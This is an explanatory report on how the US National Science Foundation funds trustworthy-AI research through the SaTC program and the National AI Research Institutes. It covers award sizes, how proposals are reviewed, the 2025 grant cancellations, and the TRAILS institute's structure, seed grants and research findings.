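# How the US National Science Foundation funds trustworthy AI: the SaTC program, the National AI Research Institutes and TRAILS

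## How each program turns money into research

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is the federal agency that funds most academic research in computer science. It invites researchers, mostly at universities, to propose projects, asks outside experts to judge the proposals, and pays for the ones it selects. Two of its programs support research on trustworthy AI. Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC) makes dozens of grants a year, each for up to $1.2 million. The National AI Research Institutes program (the AI Institutes program) makes a handful of awards at a time, each worth about $20 million. In 2023, one of these awards created the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS), led by the University of Maryland.

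Trustworthy AI is AI that deserves people's trust, and no single test settles whether a system does. In *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2021), the document that led to TRAILS, NSF lists safety, fairness, privacy, transparency, explainability, accountability, accuracy and reliability as topics that researchers have begun to work on. It also asks for systems that people actually trust, which is a separate goal because people can misjudge whether a system deserves their trust.

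Security researchers usually begin with a threat model, a description of who might attack a system, what they can do and what they want. For a spam filter, the attacker might be a spammer who can send any number of test messages and see which ones get through, but who cannot look inside the filter. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defenses against them. The spammer might reword a message until the filter misclassifies it, or slip mislabeled messages into the filter's training data so that it learns the wrong patterns.

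NSF announces what it wants to fund in a solicitation, a numbered document that sets topics, award sizes and rules. SaTC currently runs under NSF 25-515, and TRAILS was funded under NSF 22-502. The researcher responsible for a project is its principal investigator (PI), and co-PIs share the responsibility. SaTC awards grants, which leave researchers largely to manage the work themselves. The AI Institutes program uses cooperative agreements, under which NSF stays involved after making the award.

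SaTC, the older program, began in the early 2010s as Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, the successor to an NSF program called Trustworthy Computing. In December 2024 NSF relaunched it as SaTC 2.0, with a new full name. The solicitation, *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*, defines trust as people's confidence that computer systems and networks are secure, protect privacy and can withstand trouble, especially when someone means to do harm. One of the program's five broad topics now has both AI and cybersecurity in its title.

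The AI Institutes program dates from 2020. NSF opened it with five institutes and the US Department of Agriculture added two more, according to the EPSCoR/IDeA Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes research in states with little federal research funding. In 2021 NSF announced another 11, at about $20 million each over five years. That second round was the first with company money, and NSF listed Accenture, Amazon, Google and Intel as partners. The third round, in 2023, produced TRAILS and six other institutes.

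### A proposal's path through SaTC

Researchers apply for a SaTC grant by submitting a full proposal, without a letter of intent or preliminary proposal. The applicant must hold a tenured or tenure-track post, or a full-time paid research or teaching position, at a US university or nonprofit research organization. People whose main job is at a company cannot lead or co-lead a project. A university may submit any number of proposals, but one person may take part in no more than two research proposals in any 12 months.

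The research category, which NSF labels RES, covers projects ranging from one professor testing an early idea to a team spread over several universities. A project can receive up to $1.2 million and last up to four years. NSF tells applicants to base the budget on the work they propose, and says it will keep a balance of awards at all sizes. Proposals with budgets above $600,000 must meet extra requirements, including a plan for how the team will collaborate. A smaller category, SEED, funds special topics that NSF announces separately, with a limit of $300,000 over two years.

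A SaTC proposal differs from an ordinary computer science proposal mostly in how it treats threats. Applicants should explain which notion of trust they mean and describe the specific risk, malicious intent or threat model that the project addresses. They should also show what others could learn from the results beyond the system under study, and discuss how they will evaluate the work. NSF prefers security research whose principles hold across different settings and against strong attackers who adapt. It excludes projects that focus mainly on building or using attacks.

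NSF accepts proposals all year, with target dates on the last Mondays of January and September. A proposal that arrives between those dates may miss a meeting of the reviewers. As in all NSF programs, reviewers judge a proposal on its intellectual merit (its potential to advance knowledge) and its broader impacts (its potential to benefit society). A successful applicant gets either a standard grant, which NSF commits in full at the start, or a continuing grant, which it funds in stages.

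For each year, NSF planned on about $60 million and 75 awards, of which 60 would go to research and 15 to education.

### A proposal's path to an AI institute

Applying for an institute took much longer. NSF posted the solicitation for the TRAILS round on October 8, 2021, and expected the winners to start work on June 1, 2023, almost 20 months later. Each team had to choose one of six themes, such as trustworthy AI, cybersecurity or climate-smart agriculture. NSF planned two awards in education and about one in each of the other themes, including trustworthy AI.

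The first step was a preliminary proposal, due on January 14, 2022. NSF had not required one in the previous round, and added it partly to improve the full proposals and partly to spare teams from writing long ones that were unlikely to succeed. Teams were to hear the results in mid-February and had until May 13 to submit a full proposal. A university could lead at most two bids, and a senior researcher could join only one in the whole competition.

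In October 2022 NSF planned to notify the teams it wanted to question in person, and between late November and late December it would hold what it calls reverse site visits. On an ordinary site visit, reviewers travel to the applicants. On a reverse one, the applicants come to the reviewers, present their plans and answer questions. NSF expected to announce its decisions around April 2023. (One of the two education competitions ran several months ahead of this schedule.)

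The reviewers judged the plan for the organization as much as the plan for research. NSF required several institutions to work together, with a managing director separate from the lead PI, a management team and an outside advisory board. An institute had to do foundational research, meaning theory and methods that do not depend on one application, and connect it to a practical problem. It also had to train students and keep bringing in new partners. NSF warned applicants in the cybersecurity theme against bids that looked like many small proposals on disconnected problems. SaTC is designed to fund roughly that range of work, but through separate grants.

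NSF expected to provide $140 million for seven institutes, at $16 million to $20 million each over four to five years, with some of the money coming from other funders. The Department of Agriculture paid the full cost of the agriculture theme. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards, paid part of the cost of the trustworthy AI theme and wanted to work with the winner on benchmarks and testing. The Department of Homeland Security and IBM helped pay for the cybersecurity theme, which produced ACTION, an institute led by the University of California, Santa Barbara.

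IBM donated to NSF rather than to an institute, and it could not join any bid in the theme it was supporting. It had no part in the expert review. After the review, NSF could show IBM the proposals still under consideration, along with unsigned reviews, and would consider its views before making the final choice itself. IBM would also receive a free license to use inventions from the institute's research, unless it declined. There is no equivalent license in SaTC, where companies do not pay into the program. None of these terms applied to TRAILS, because IBM supported only the cybersecurity theme.

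### The difference in scale

| | SaTC 2.0 research grant | AI institute (2021 solicitation) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest award | $1.2 million | $20 million |
| Longest duration | 4 years | 5 years |
| Largest award, per year | $0.3 million | $4 million |
| Awards planned | About 60 a year | 7 in one round |
| Proposals per senior researcher | 2 in any 12 months | 1 in the round |

One $20 million institute costs as much as about 17 SaTC research grants of the largest size, or 25 SaTC awards of average size ($60 million divided by 75 awards is $800,000). That average is a little misleading because it includes 15 education awards, most of which could not exceed $500,000. If all 15 had cost that much, the 60 research grants would have averaged $875,000, and an institute would cost as much as about 23 of them.

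Part of the gap exists because an institute can run a year longer than the longest SaTC grant. In any single year, the largest institute gets about 13 times as much as the largest grant. Institutes also support more people. A SaTC grant may support one professor and a few students, while an institute divides its money among several universities and also pays for management, training and outreach, so the difference per researcher is much smaller than the difference per award.

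At the planned rate, SaTC would take two years and four months to commit the $140 million that NSF expected to spend on seven institutes, and would make about 175 awards with it. A funder therefore has to weigh many separate projects, most of them small enough to fail without much notice, against a few large ones that can attempt work no single SaTC grant could cover.

SaTC also used to make center-sized awards, called Frontiers, worth up to about $10 million each. In 2018 one of them created the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, a five-year effort led by Pennsylvania State University to study attacks on learning systems and defenses against them. NSF was still making Frontier awards in 2022, but SaTC 2.0 has no such category, and NSF now caps every research proposal at $1.2 million. The largest SaTC award has fallen from about half the size of an institute award to about 6 percent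 of it.

These are all planning figures that depend on available funds, and NSF's actual spending can be higher or lower. On its *Super Intelligence* page, NSF says it invests over $700 million a year in AI. (NSF is adopting the term "super intelligence" in its communications under an executive order of September 29, 2026.) At $4 million a year each, 29 institutes would cost $116 million a year, about a sixth of NSF's AI total, and partners cover some of that cost. SaTC's $60 million is harder to compare with the total because much of it goes to security and privacy research unrelated to AI.

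### Where the programs stand in late 2026

SaTC is open for research proposals. In May 2026, NSF's program page for SaTC 2.0 still listed NSF 25-515 as the current solicitation, and under its rules the next target date is January 25, 2027. NSF stopped accepting SaTC education proposals in July 2025 and now directs those applicants to two other programs, one for scholarships and teaching in AI and cybersecurity and one for research on computing education. NSF has not promised to move the education money to research, but the pause could leave more for research if the planned $60 million has stayed the same.

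The AI Institutes program is currently closed to new applicants. Its most recent solicitation, NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2023), offered $100 million for about five institutes in astronomy, materials research and "strengthening AI," with money from the Simons Foundation, Capital One, Intel and others. The last deadline for full proposals was May 17, 2024. NSF's program page still listed those themes in November 2026. A copy of the agency's notice kept by Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software, describes the program as "awaiting a new solicitation" and not accepting proposals.

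But in August 2026, *UD to Lead $21.5 Million NSF National AI Institute*, from the University of Delaware's news service, UDaily, announced a five-year award for a new institute on cooperation between people and AI, starting with physical therapy. The announcement gives the award number, 2433450, but doesn't name the solicitation. HigherGov, a database of government awards, lists a Brown University institute under the 2023 solicitation with the number 2433429. NSF numbers proposals roughly in the order they arrive, with the fiscal year in the first two digits, so the two proposals probably reached the agency at about the same time, in the spring of 2024.

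Delaware most likely won a place in the last competition and waited more than two years for the award. This is an inference, and the $21.5 million award counts against it because it exceeds that solicitation's $20 million limit, although NSF may have added money later. Either way, the award is weak evidence that a team without an institute could apply for one today.

The number of institutes is also slightly uncertain. After the 2025 awards, NSF AIVO, the organization that connects the institutes, counted 29. Delaware's institute would bring the total to 30. Granted's *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026) reports that NSF declined to renew an institute led by the University of Oklahoma. That institute is now spending its remaining funds, and when it closes the count should return to 29, unless others have opened or closed.

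## Which questions about trustworthy AI go to which program

A study of trustworthy AI usually belongs in SaTC if it involves an attacker. A study of whether an AI system is unfair, hard to understand or trusted for the wrong reasons fits better in the AI Institutes program, whose 2021 solicitation had a theme on trustworthy AI. This rule works for most projects, but the programs overlap on privacy, deceptive data and how people come to trust a system.

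### What SaTC accepts and turns away

Every SaTC proposal must describe a threat, and NSF also uses this requirement to decide which work to turn away. If security, privacy and malice are a small part of a proposal, and its main contribution would count as ordinary computer science, NSF directs the applicant to its core computing programs. It also sends applicants there if they study reliability when nobody is trying to break or deceive the system. A method that keeps a car's vision software working in fog would therefore fall outside SaTC, but one that protects the software from misleading stickers on road signs could qualify.

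Besides technical work, SaTC accepts social and behavioral research on subjects such as usable security tools and the risks that online threats pose to particular groups.

In the program's topic on cybersecurity and AI, NSF treats AI as something that can both damage and strengthen trust in cyberspace. It gives four examples of suitable research:

- attacks on AI systems themselves, including adversarial machine learning
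- attackers' use of AI against people, information and computer systems
- responsible use of AI to predict, detect and respond to attacks
- privacy-preserving machine learning, which limits what a model reveals about the people in its training data

The solicitation before SaTC 2.0, NSF's *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)*, had already added the security of generative AI. Fairness and explainability are not among the four examples, but an applicant could still study them in SaTC by connecting them to a threat, for instance by asking whether an attacker can use a model's explanations to work out how to fool it.

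### What the Trustworthy AI theme required

For the Trustworthy AI theme, NSF required every team to cover three dimensions.

The first, foundations of trust and trustworthiness, covers what makes an AI system deserve trust and what leads people to trust it. NSF compared AI systems with cars and electric lighting, which people trust because they are predictable, meet measurable standards and come with someone to call when they break. NSF argued that as AI systems grow more complex, the requirements for trusting them become more like those for trusting another person. People want to know that a system will act in their interests, obey the law and take their values into account.

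Building trustworthy systems is the engineering dimension. A system should estimate how reliable it is in a given situation, detect when a task exceeds its abilities, recover when conditions change, and report all this to its users in time. NSF also counted how people build a system, including who is on the team and how they test and audit the result. A system also has to cope with untrusted actors and with data designed to fool it, but attackers are one of many concerns here, whereas SaTC usually starts with them.

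The third dimension, ethical and societal considerations, concerns the people a system affects and the institutions it has to work within. A single system may affect groups with very different beliefs and circumstances. NSF called this area relatively underdeveloped and said progress would require technologists and social scientists to work together.

A team had to integrate all three dimensions, develop sound ways to measure progress in each, and work on at least one use of AI that significantly affects people. A new fairness metric or a survey of public attitudes alone would not have been enough.

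### Why the cybersecurity theme was not for general adversarial machine learning

The same solicitation had a cybersecurity theme, but NSF warned that proposals mainly about general adversarial machine learning, which studies how to attack and defend AI, were unlikely to fit. NSF wanted advances in AI agents, meaning systems that reason and act with some independence among many other agents, both human and machine.

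Much research on adversarial machine learning is about how to fool or protect a single model, such as an image classifier. NSF wanted the institute to go beyond individual weaknesses and study coordinated attacks on many systems at once. The theme still covered poisoned training data and misleading inputs, but as threats to the agents that the institute would build. NSF may also have wanted to avoid paying twice for the same work, since SaTC was already funding a large center on attacks against learning systems, though the solicitation doesn't give that as a reason.

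The winner was ACTION, the AI Institute for Agent-based Cyber Threat Intelligence and Operation. It aims to develop AI agents that work with human security staff to anticipate attacks, detect them, respond and recover. If someone logs in at 3 a.m. with a stolen password and then runs an unusual database search, a conventional tool might raise two separate alarms. An agent of the kind NSF described would try to infer the intruder's plan from the two events, then decide whether to block the account itself or ask a person first.

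NSF's list of possible topics for the theme included "active defenses and strategic counterattacks." SaTC 2.0 excludes projects that focus mainly on offensive techniques, so an institute might be able to study a counterattacking agent that could not be the main focus of a SaTC grant.

### Sorting four invented projects

Suppose a team wants to protect medical image classifiers from data poisoning by an attacker who can alter 1 percent of the training images. This is a SaTC project because the threat is specific and adversarial machine learning is one of the program's examples. To be competitive, the team should show that the defense works beyond one hospital's software and still works when the attacker knows about it. A trustworthy AI institute could include the same work, but only as part of a much larger research effort.

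**A study of when teachers over-trust a chatbot** gives teachers a chatbot that is sometimes wrong and records when they accept its mistakes. It is a poor fit for SaTC because it involves no attacker, but its question is central to the first dimension of the Trustworthy AI theme. However, the AI Institutes program takes no single-study proposals, and in the 2021 competition NSF could return any bid below $16 million without review. A small project can get money from the program only through an institute, either because the researcher belongs to its team or because the institute passes on some of its funding, for example as a seed grant (a small award to start a project).

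Outside the two programs, the researchers could apply to NSF's current solicitation for general computing research, *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)*. They could also change their question to ask how teachers respond when someone has secretly manipulated the chatbot to mislead them. The study would then have a threat model and could go to SaTC.

**Planning agents that defend a network.** These agents predict an intruder's next steps and choose a response, which almost exactly matches the cybersecurity theme. The project belongs in ACTION if it needs new reasoning and planning methods that must work together across many systems. A narrower version could go to SaTC, which also covers using AI to respond to attacks. A team that only wanted to apply existing AI methods to a security problem would have been a weak candidate for the institute.

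**Privacy-preserving learning, tested for public acceptance.** Several hospitals train a model together without pooling their patients' records, and the researchers then ask patients whether they would agree to take part. This is the hardest of the four to place. It fits SaTC because the program covers both the technical and human sides of privacy, and the threat is that someone could reconstruct a patient's record from the finished model. But the institutes' Trustworthy AI theme also covers privacy, and NSF wanted its systems to be ones that people actually trust. As a stand-alone project it should go to SaTC, which can fund computer scientists and social scientists on one grant. It would suit an institute better if patients helped decide what the system should do and the results fed into wider work on governing medical AI.

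NSF did not repeat either theme in its 2023 solicitation for AI institutes, so researchers can now join that side of the work only through the institutes that already exist.

### Shared ground without shared planning

The programs overlap in four areas. The last project shows two of them, privacy and human trust, and the others are robustness to deceptive data and measurement. On measurement, NSF tells SaTC applicants to discuss evaluation and reproducibility, and encourages work on metrics and datasets. It wanted the trustworthy AI institute to find ways to certify systems, in addition to the benchmark work with NIST.

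Some of this overlap comes from federal strategy. NSF describes SaTC 2.0 as strongly aligned with the 2023 Federal Cybersecurity Research and Development Strategic Plan, which aims to make attacking a system take more resources than defending it. NSF also cites two national privacy strategies and the 2023 update of the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan, which SaTC draws on for the idea that AI must be trustworthy and safe. The AI Institutes solicitation cites the 2019 update of the same AI plan, but for the plan's first objective, long-term investment in AI research.

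There is little evidence of closer coordination. Neither solicitation includes a joint competition or funding for projects that span the two programs. The outside funders of the two institute themes, NIST, Homeland Security and IBM, are not listed as funders in the SaTC 2.0 solicitation. All four of the directorates (NSF's main divisions by field) behind SaTC also appear among the funding codes on the institutes solicitation. The same parts of NSF can therefore pay for both programs, but that does not show that they plan the two together.

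It is harder to judge from the contact listings whether anyone works on both programs. NSF lists 17 people as SaTC contacts, including one from the division that handles AI research, but the institutes solicitation gives only a team mailbox.

The SaTC 2.0 solicitation also lists many other programs for proposals that don't fit, including ones in core computing, cyber-physical systems, health, robotics, the security of research computing and the transfer of privacy tools into practice. It leaves out the AI Institutes program, which is understandable because that program's last deadline had passed seven months before NSF published the list, and a $500,000 project would have been too small for it anyway. Judging by the solicitations, the two programs pursue their priorities in parallel. Their staff may well talk to each other, but the rules for applicants don't connect the programs.

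### What NSF's 2025 priorities changed

Both programs used to cover research on false information online. NSF's *Inviting Proposals Related to Information Integrity to the Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace*, a letter to researchers that the agency has since archived, encouraged SaTC proposals on how manipulated information spreads, what harm it does and how to counter it. The institutes program's 2021 cybersecurity theme listed "counter narratives to misinformation" as a possible topic.

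NSF reversed course on misinformation research in 2025. In an executive order on January 20, President Trump accused the federal government of infringing free speech in the name of fighting misinformation. In guidance on its new priorities, first issued that April, NSF (2025) ruled out support for research aimed at combating misinformation or disinformation that "could be used to infringe" on Americans' protected speech. It also began canceling active grants.

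The first reports, such as Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025), counted about 430 canceled grants worth $328 million. By mid-May the total had passed 1,400 grants worth over $1 billion, according to the New York Times article *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation* (Myers, 2025). Most of them concerned diversity, equity and inclusion. For *Misinformation Research at the National Science Foundation*, Bainbridge (2025) searched NSF's grant abstracts for misinformation and related terms and found 68 canceled grants, about 4 percent of the 1,752 cancellations on the list NSF published on May 23.

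An earlier estimate was higher. For Indicator's *NSF cuts millions in committed support for misinformation research*, a reporter contacted the lead researchers on 136 grants, heard from 28 and confirmed at least 25 cancellations, some of them in cybersecurity. The article suggested that the total was four or five times larger, which would mean 100 to 125 grants. Bainbridge's later count suggests that this was too high, perhaps because researchers who had lost a grant were more likely to reply. However, the two searches may not have covered the same grants.

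None of these counts separates SaTC's losses from the rest of NSF's. Bainbridge identifies the Computer and Network Systems division, which leads SaTC, as a major funder of misinformation research. SaTC therefore probably lost some grants, but there is no good basis for saying how many.

The cuts also affected technical work close to SaTC's AI topic. Myers describes a canceled project at the Rochester Institute of Technology on detecting AI-made photos and videos, and another at the University of Colorado Boulder on getting around censorship in China. Indicator found at least two canceled projects on authenticating images and videos. SaTC 2.0 still lists "provenance and authenticity" among its suitable subjects, so a new proposal on detecting deepfakes could fit the solicitation but conflict with the agency-wide policy. NSF returns proposals that conflict with its priorities without completing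 their review, sometimes after outside experts have submitted their assessments.

Adversarial machine learning and privacy look safer. NSF names AI as an administration priority, and nothing in its new guidance rules out research on attacks against AI systems. SaTC's planned budget is still $60 million in the program's federal grants listing (NSF, 2024), last updated in October 2026. The pause in education proposals began during the same period, but NSF's *SaTC Program Update* (2025) attributes it to a revision of that category and does not mention the new priorities.

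After a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction on June 23, 2025, NSF reinstated the canceled grants it covered. In April 2026 NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, saying that researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. The researchers say they received none. Two of the 18 were grants that NSF had terminated in 2025 and a court had restored, according to Ross (2026) in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF*, an article for Grant Witness, which tracks the cuts. Ross adds that suspensions do not appear in public grant records, and that as of May 2026 NSF had not updated its list of terminated grants since June 2025.

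## How TRAILS works and what it has produced

NSF chose TRAILS under the Trustworthy AI theme. The University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023) announced the $20 million award on May 4, 2023. In that announcement, Hal Daumé III, the computer scientist who directs the institute, said people can "overtrust" an AI system by relying on it for things it can't do, or "undertrust" it by avoiding it when it would help them. TRAILS tries to make people's trust match what a system deserves by involving those the system affects in its design, testing and governance.

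### The award

The award, NSF number 2229885, runs from June 1, 2023, to May 31, 2028. NSF commits the money in stages. It began with $2.25 million and had committed $17,190,049 by September 10, 2025, according to HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*. That was 86 percent of the $20 million, less than halfway through the award. NSF may have committed some of the remaining $2.8 million or so since then. TRAILS may have spent much less than NSF had committed.

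The University of Maryland College of Information's undated project page, *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, lists a lower figure of $7,626,273 awarded "to date". HigherGov lists the same amount in its breakdown by federal account, so the lower figure may be an earlier total or cover only part of the award. The $17.2 million figure is better because it is dated and includes every commitment since the start.

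NIST (2023) does not say how much of the money it provides.

### Who does what

The University of Maryland holds the award, and Daumé is its lead PI. Maryland contributes most of the machine learning expertise, and George Washington University covers law, policy and systems engineering. Morgan State University works on education and with local communities, and Cornell University studies how people judge risk and make decisions. TRAILS set its budget so that no university receives more than half of the money.

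George Washington University's *GW to Co-Lead New $20 million NSF Artificial Intelligence Institute* (2023) describes the university as a co-leader. Its role supports that description, since its faculty lead two of the four lines of research, which TRAILS calls thrusts. One of these faculty members, the engineer David Broniatowski, is also the institute's deputy director. Virginia Byrne, an education researcher, leads the work at Morgan State, and the psychologist Valerie Reyna leads it at Cornell. The managing director, Darren Cambridge, handles daily operations.

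NIST both funds TRAILS and does research with it, on topics ranging from benchmarks to ways of certifying AI systems, according to TRAILS's *Research*. The two also co-hosted the first plenary meeting of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST set up to involve companies, universities and others in its work on AI safety.

TRAILS has grown well beyond its founding team to more than 100 researchers, according to GW Today's *Researchers at the Heart of AI Look to the Future* (2026). Those at George Washington University come from all 10 of the university's schools.

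### Four research thrusts and two areas of use

TRAILS's announcements don't assign each small project to a thrust, but the subjects usually make the match clear.

The participatory design thrust, led by the Maryland information scientist Katie Shilton, involves users and affected groups in making AI systems. In one project, researchers at Maryland and Morgan State are asking young people, parents and teachers what "AI literacy" means to them and what support they would need to learn it. The answers are meant to guide the design of an AI-based learning environment.

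Tom Goldstein, a Maryland computer scientist, leads the work on methods and metrics. One project in this area tries to define "effort-aware fairness." Suppose two people with the same bank balance apply for a loan, but one inherited the money and the other got out of debt and saved it. A fairness test based only on their current finances treats them alike. The new measure would also count the effort each person made, according to Maryland Today's *$1.5M in Grants Target Trustworthy AI Development* (2024). Effort is hard to observe, though, and a lender would need data on applicants' pasts to estimate it.

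Broniatowski's thrust, sense-making, is about how people interpret AI systems and decide whether to trust them. Marine Carpuat and Ge Gao at Maryland are studying machine translation, which people often use because they can't read the original. The researchers want to know how users decide that a translation is wrong and whether training can improve those judgments.

Susan Ariel Aaronson, a George Washington professor of international affairs, leads the work on participatory governance, which covers laws, policies and public accountability. A project that TRAILS funded in 2026 follows local officials in Maryland and Washington, D.C., as they turn broad AI principles into everyday decisions, and will produce guidance for other cities and counties. The original plan also included ethnographers who would observe TRAILS and its partners and record how technical choices affect governance.

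The award names two areas for applying this research. The first is systems that spread information, such as social media platforms. Researchers at Maryland and George Washington are building a simulation of how different platforms handle vital and harmful content during a disaster. The second is "energy-intensive systems," such as autonomous systems. In this area, TRAILS has funded work on self-driving cars, in collaboration with a Federal Highway Administration lab, and on drones that must react quickly to obstacles and changing light. Many other TRAILS projects, on subjects such as copyright, smoking and schooling, fit neither area well.

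### Seed grants

TRAILS gives some of its money to small teams as seed grants. Any faculty member at the four universities, including those outside the institute, could apply for the second round.

| Round | Grants | Total | Average | Examples of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 8 | $1.5 million | $188,000 | Quitting smoking with a chatbot, robots for families of autistic children, AI art and copyright |
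| September 2024 | 5 | $685,000 | $137,000 | Self-driving cars, AI health advice, social media in a crisis |
| July 2025 | 7 | $750,000 | $107,000 | Public tests of AI models, evacuation decisions in wildfires, copyright trials |
| August 2026 | 5 | $515,000 | $103,000 | Drones, trust after AI failures, AI in local government |
| All rounds | 25 | $3.45 million | $138,000 | |

The figures come from *TRAILS AI Institute Announces First Round of Seed Funding* (2024), published by UMIACS, the Maryland computing institute that gives TRAILS administrative support; Maryland Today's *New AI Seed Grants Support Trustworthy Tech*; TRAILS (2025); and Ventsias (2026). Three of the four totals are rounded down slightly.

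Seed grants account for about 17 percent of the $20 million award. The average grant is about a sixth of the average SaTC award, which is enough for a pilot study but rarely for several years of work. TRAILS expects the teams to use their early results to win larger grants elsewhere.

Broniatowski's main example of this is a second-round project by researchers at Morgan State and Maryland. They set out to adapt AI tools made for teachers of core subjects so that music, art and physical education teachers could use them too. In Maryland Today's *$750K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-Led Coalition on Trustworthy AI*, Broniatowski says the work led to a series of grants, including $4.5 million from the Gates and Walton foundations. That grant is larger than all of TRAILS's seed funding. But it pays for research on teaching mathematics, a core subject of the kind the seed project was trying to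 move beyond, so the seed project was probably only part of the reason for it.

Other projects have continued inside TRAILS. In the first round, Robert Brauneis, a law professor at George Washington, joined a computer scientist to study whether an artist's style is distinctive enough for copyright law to protect. In the third round, Brauneis and two Cornell psychologists planned experiments on potential jurors. Some would read about works that share a general "concept and feel," others about works that share surface details, and the researchers would compare how similar each group found the works. Courts have to judge similarity when artists sue AI companies, and there is little evidence on how jurors do it.

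TRAILS also runs a smaller program for education and public outreach. In March 2026 it announced 11 awards of up to $25,000 each (University of Maryland, *TRAILS Announces 11 Broader Impact Awards*). They pay for projects such as training librarians to use AI search tools, helping parents of children in special education, and running a game show in which teams learn when to trust an AI's answers.

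### What the research has found

Researchers can measure overtrust and undertrust separately. If an AI system gives a person 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and the person accepts 75 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones, they have relied on the system too much in 15 cases and too little in 5. Telling this person to be more skeptical might prevent some of the 15 errors but add to the 5. People need to be able to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so TRAILS researchers study how they make that decision.

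Two of the institute's 2026 papers deal with it directly. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studies what leads people answering questions with an AI partner to trust it and hand questions over to it. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-MT Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) examines what people believe about a speech translation system while working with it. Carpuat co-wrote the second paper, which appears to continue the translation project from the first seed round.

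One study shows how leaving a task entirely to AI can give worse results. Topic models sort a large collection of documents by subject, so that a historian, for example, can see what thousands of letters are about without reading them all. In *LLMs Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) compared older statistical topic models with newer ones based on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. People used the tools to categorize a set of documents, and the researchers compared how much they had learned. The older tools did fairly well, while the LLM-based ones sometimes produced false information. The best results came from BASS, the researchers' own system, in which a person works with the language model.

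This is a better test than asking whether a list of topics looks sensible, because a plausible list can still mislead readers. The test has two limits. A system that needs a person's help takes up that person's time, which matters when there are millions of documents. The models in the study also date from 2025 or earlier, so today's models may make fewer things up.

Testing with people is slow, so in another TRAILS paper, *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to reproduce the answers people give when they judge whether a topic model's output makes sense. Its scores matched the ground truth more closely than previous evaluation methods did. This could make testing much cheaper, but a language model may miss the same mistakes as the LLM-based tools it evaluates, so researchers would still need to check its answers against people's from time to time.

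An easy test can also create overtrust by making a system look more capable than it is. For *AUDITA*, Kabir, Kurdydyk and colleagues (2026) collected difficult questions from the web that require listening to a recording. People found these much harder than questions from older tests, and existing audio models struggled with them. This shows that the older tests were too easy, but not how much people would trust the models in practice.

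Some of the institute's work has moved into public use. TRAILS's *Partnerships* lists three examples:

- Binoculars, a tool for detecting AI-generated content, which TRAILS says has been integrated into Wikipedia
- BeFreeBot, a chatbot for people trying to quit smoking, which connects with the US government's SmokeFree.gov site
- REL.AI, a company that TRAILS researchers founded to detect false statements by language models

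TRAILS does not say how many people use these tools or how well they work outside the laboratory. The institute's achievements are also hard to separate from its members' other work. TRAILS's *News* includes projects with other funders, such as a $7 million project on programming supercomputers that Goldstein leads for the Department of Energy.

The institute reaches policymakers through an AI study group it started with the Congressional AI Staff Association and an annual conference, TRAILSCon. The first TRAILSCon, in February 2025, drew 450 people from 192 organizations, according to TRAILS's *Outreach*.

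### Federal cuts and political pressure

TRAILS was an obvious candidate for the cuts that followed NSF's change of priorities in 2025, because the award's official description promises to expand education for "historically marginalized and minoritized groups." Early that year, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, published a database of more than 3,400 NSF grants that he said promoted diversity, equity and inclusion or "neo-Marxist" ideas. In the committee's *Cruz-Led Investigation Uncovers $2 Billion in Woke DEI Grants at NSF*, he called on Congress to "end the politicization of NSF funding."

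The award nevertheless appears to have survived. HigherGov still listed it as ongoing in September 2025, after the main wave of cancellations, and TRAILS has announced two rounds of seed grants since the cuts began. Smaller losses are still possible, including cuts to other NSF grants that TRAILS members hold.

TRAILS does not appear to have answered the criticism publicly, but some of its language has changed. In 2023 it promised to draw on "communities whose voices have previously been marginalized," a phrase that still appears on one version of its home page. On the version that George Washington University hosts, TRAILS refers only to "communities" and aims to create "equal opportunities for all Americans to shape and benefit from AI." By July 2025 TRAILS was also stressing innovation and competitiveness in its seed grant announcement. The new wording fits the administration's priorities,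 but TRAILS does not explain the difference, and the two web pages are undated.

The choice of projects may have shifted too. The second seed round included a study of how people respond to false health information from chatbots, and the disaster simulation also deals with harmful content. None of the 12 projects chosen since then has misinformation as its stated subject. That could reflect NSF's new policy or just the proposals TRAILS received.

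### What could happen in 2028

TRAILS's funding ends at the end of May 2028 unless NSF renews the award. Granted describes a renewal process much like a new competition. An institute talks to its NSF program officer in the fourth year and submits a proposal by the end of October in the fifth. Outside experts review the proposal and may also see the institute's annual evaluation reports. A decision takes about six months. On that schedule, TRAILS is now in its fourth year, when those talks would begin. It would have to apply by the end of October 2027 and would hear around April 2028, a month before the award ends.

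The record so far is mostly encouraging. In July 2025, NSF announced new awards for three of the institutes it had started in 2020, which work on machine learning, classroom AI and the design of molecules. In 2026 it renewed a fourth, the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI), which applies AI to physics. IAIFI confirms the five-year renewal, and MIT News reports that its annual funding will rise from $4 million to $4.98 million. Granted reports that AI4OPT, a younger institute that works on optimization, received $20 million for another five years starting in October 2026.

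The exception is AI2ES, the University of Oklahoma institute for trustworthy AI in weather, climate and coastal oceanography, which is now winding down. Its director, Amy McGovern, confirmed to FedScoop, a government technology news site, that it had lost its renewal. NPR also covered the loss in *The federal government ends funding for an ambitious AI project* (Riddle, 2025). McGovern argued that smaller grants to one or two researchers could not replace the collaboration among AI2ES's universities. NSF praised the institutes in general and said more awards were possible if Congress provided the money, but gave no specific reason for the decision.

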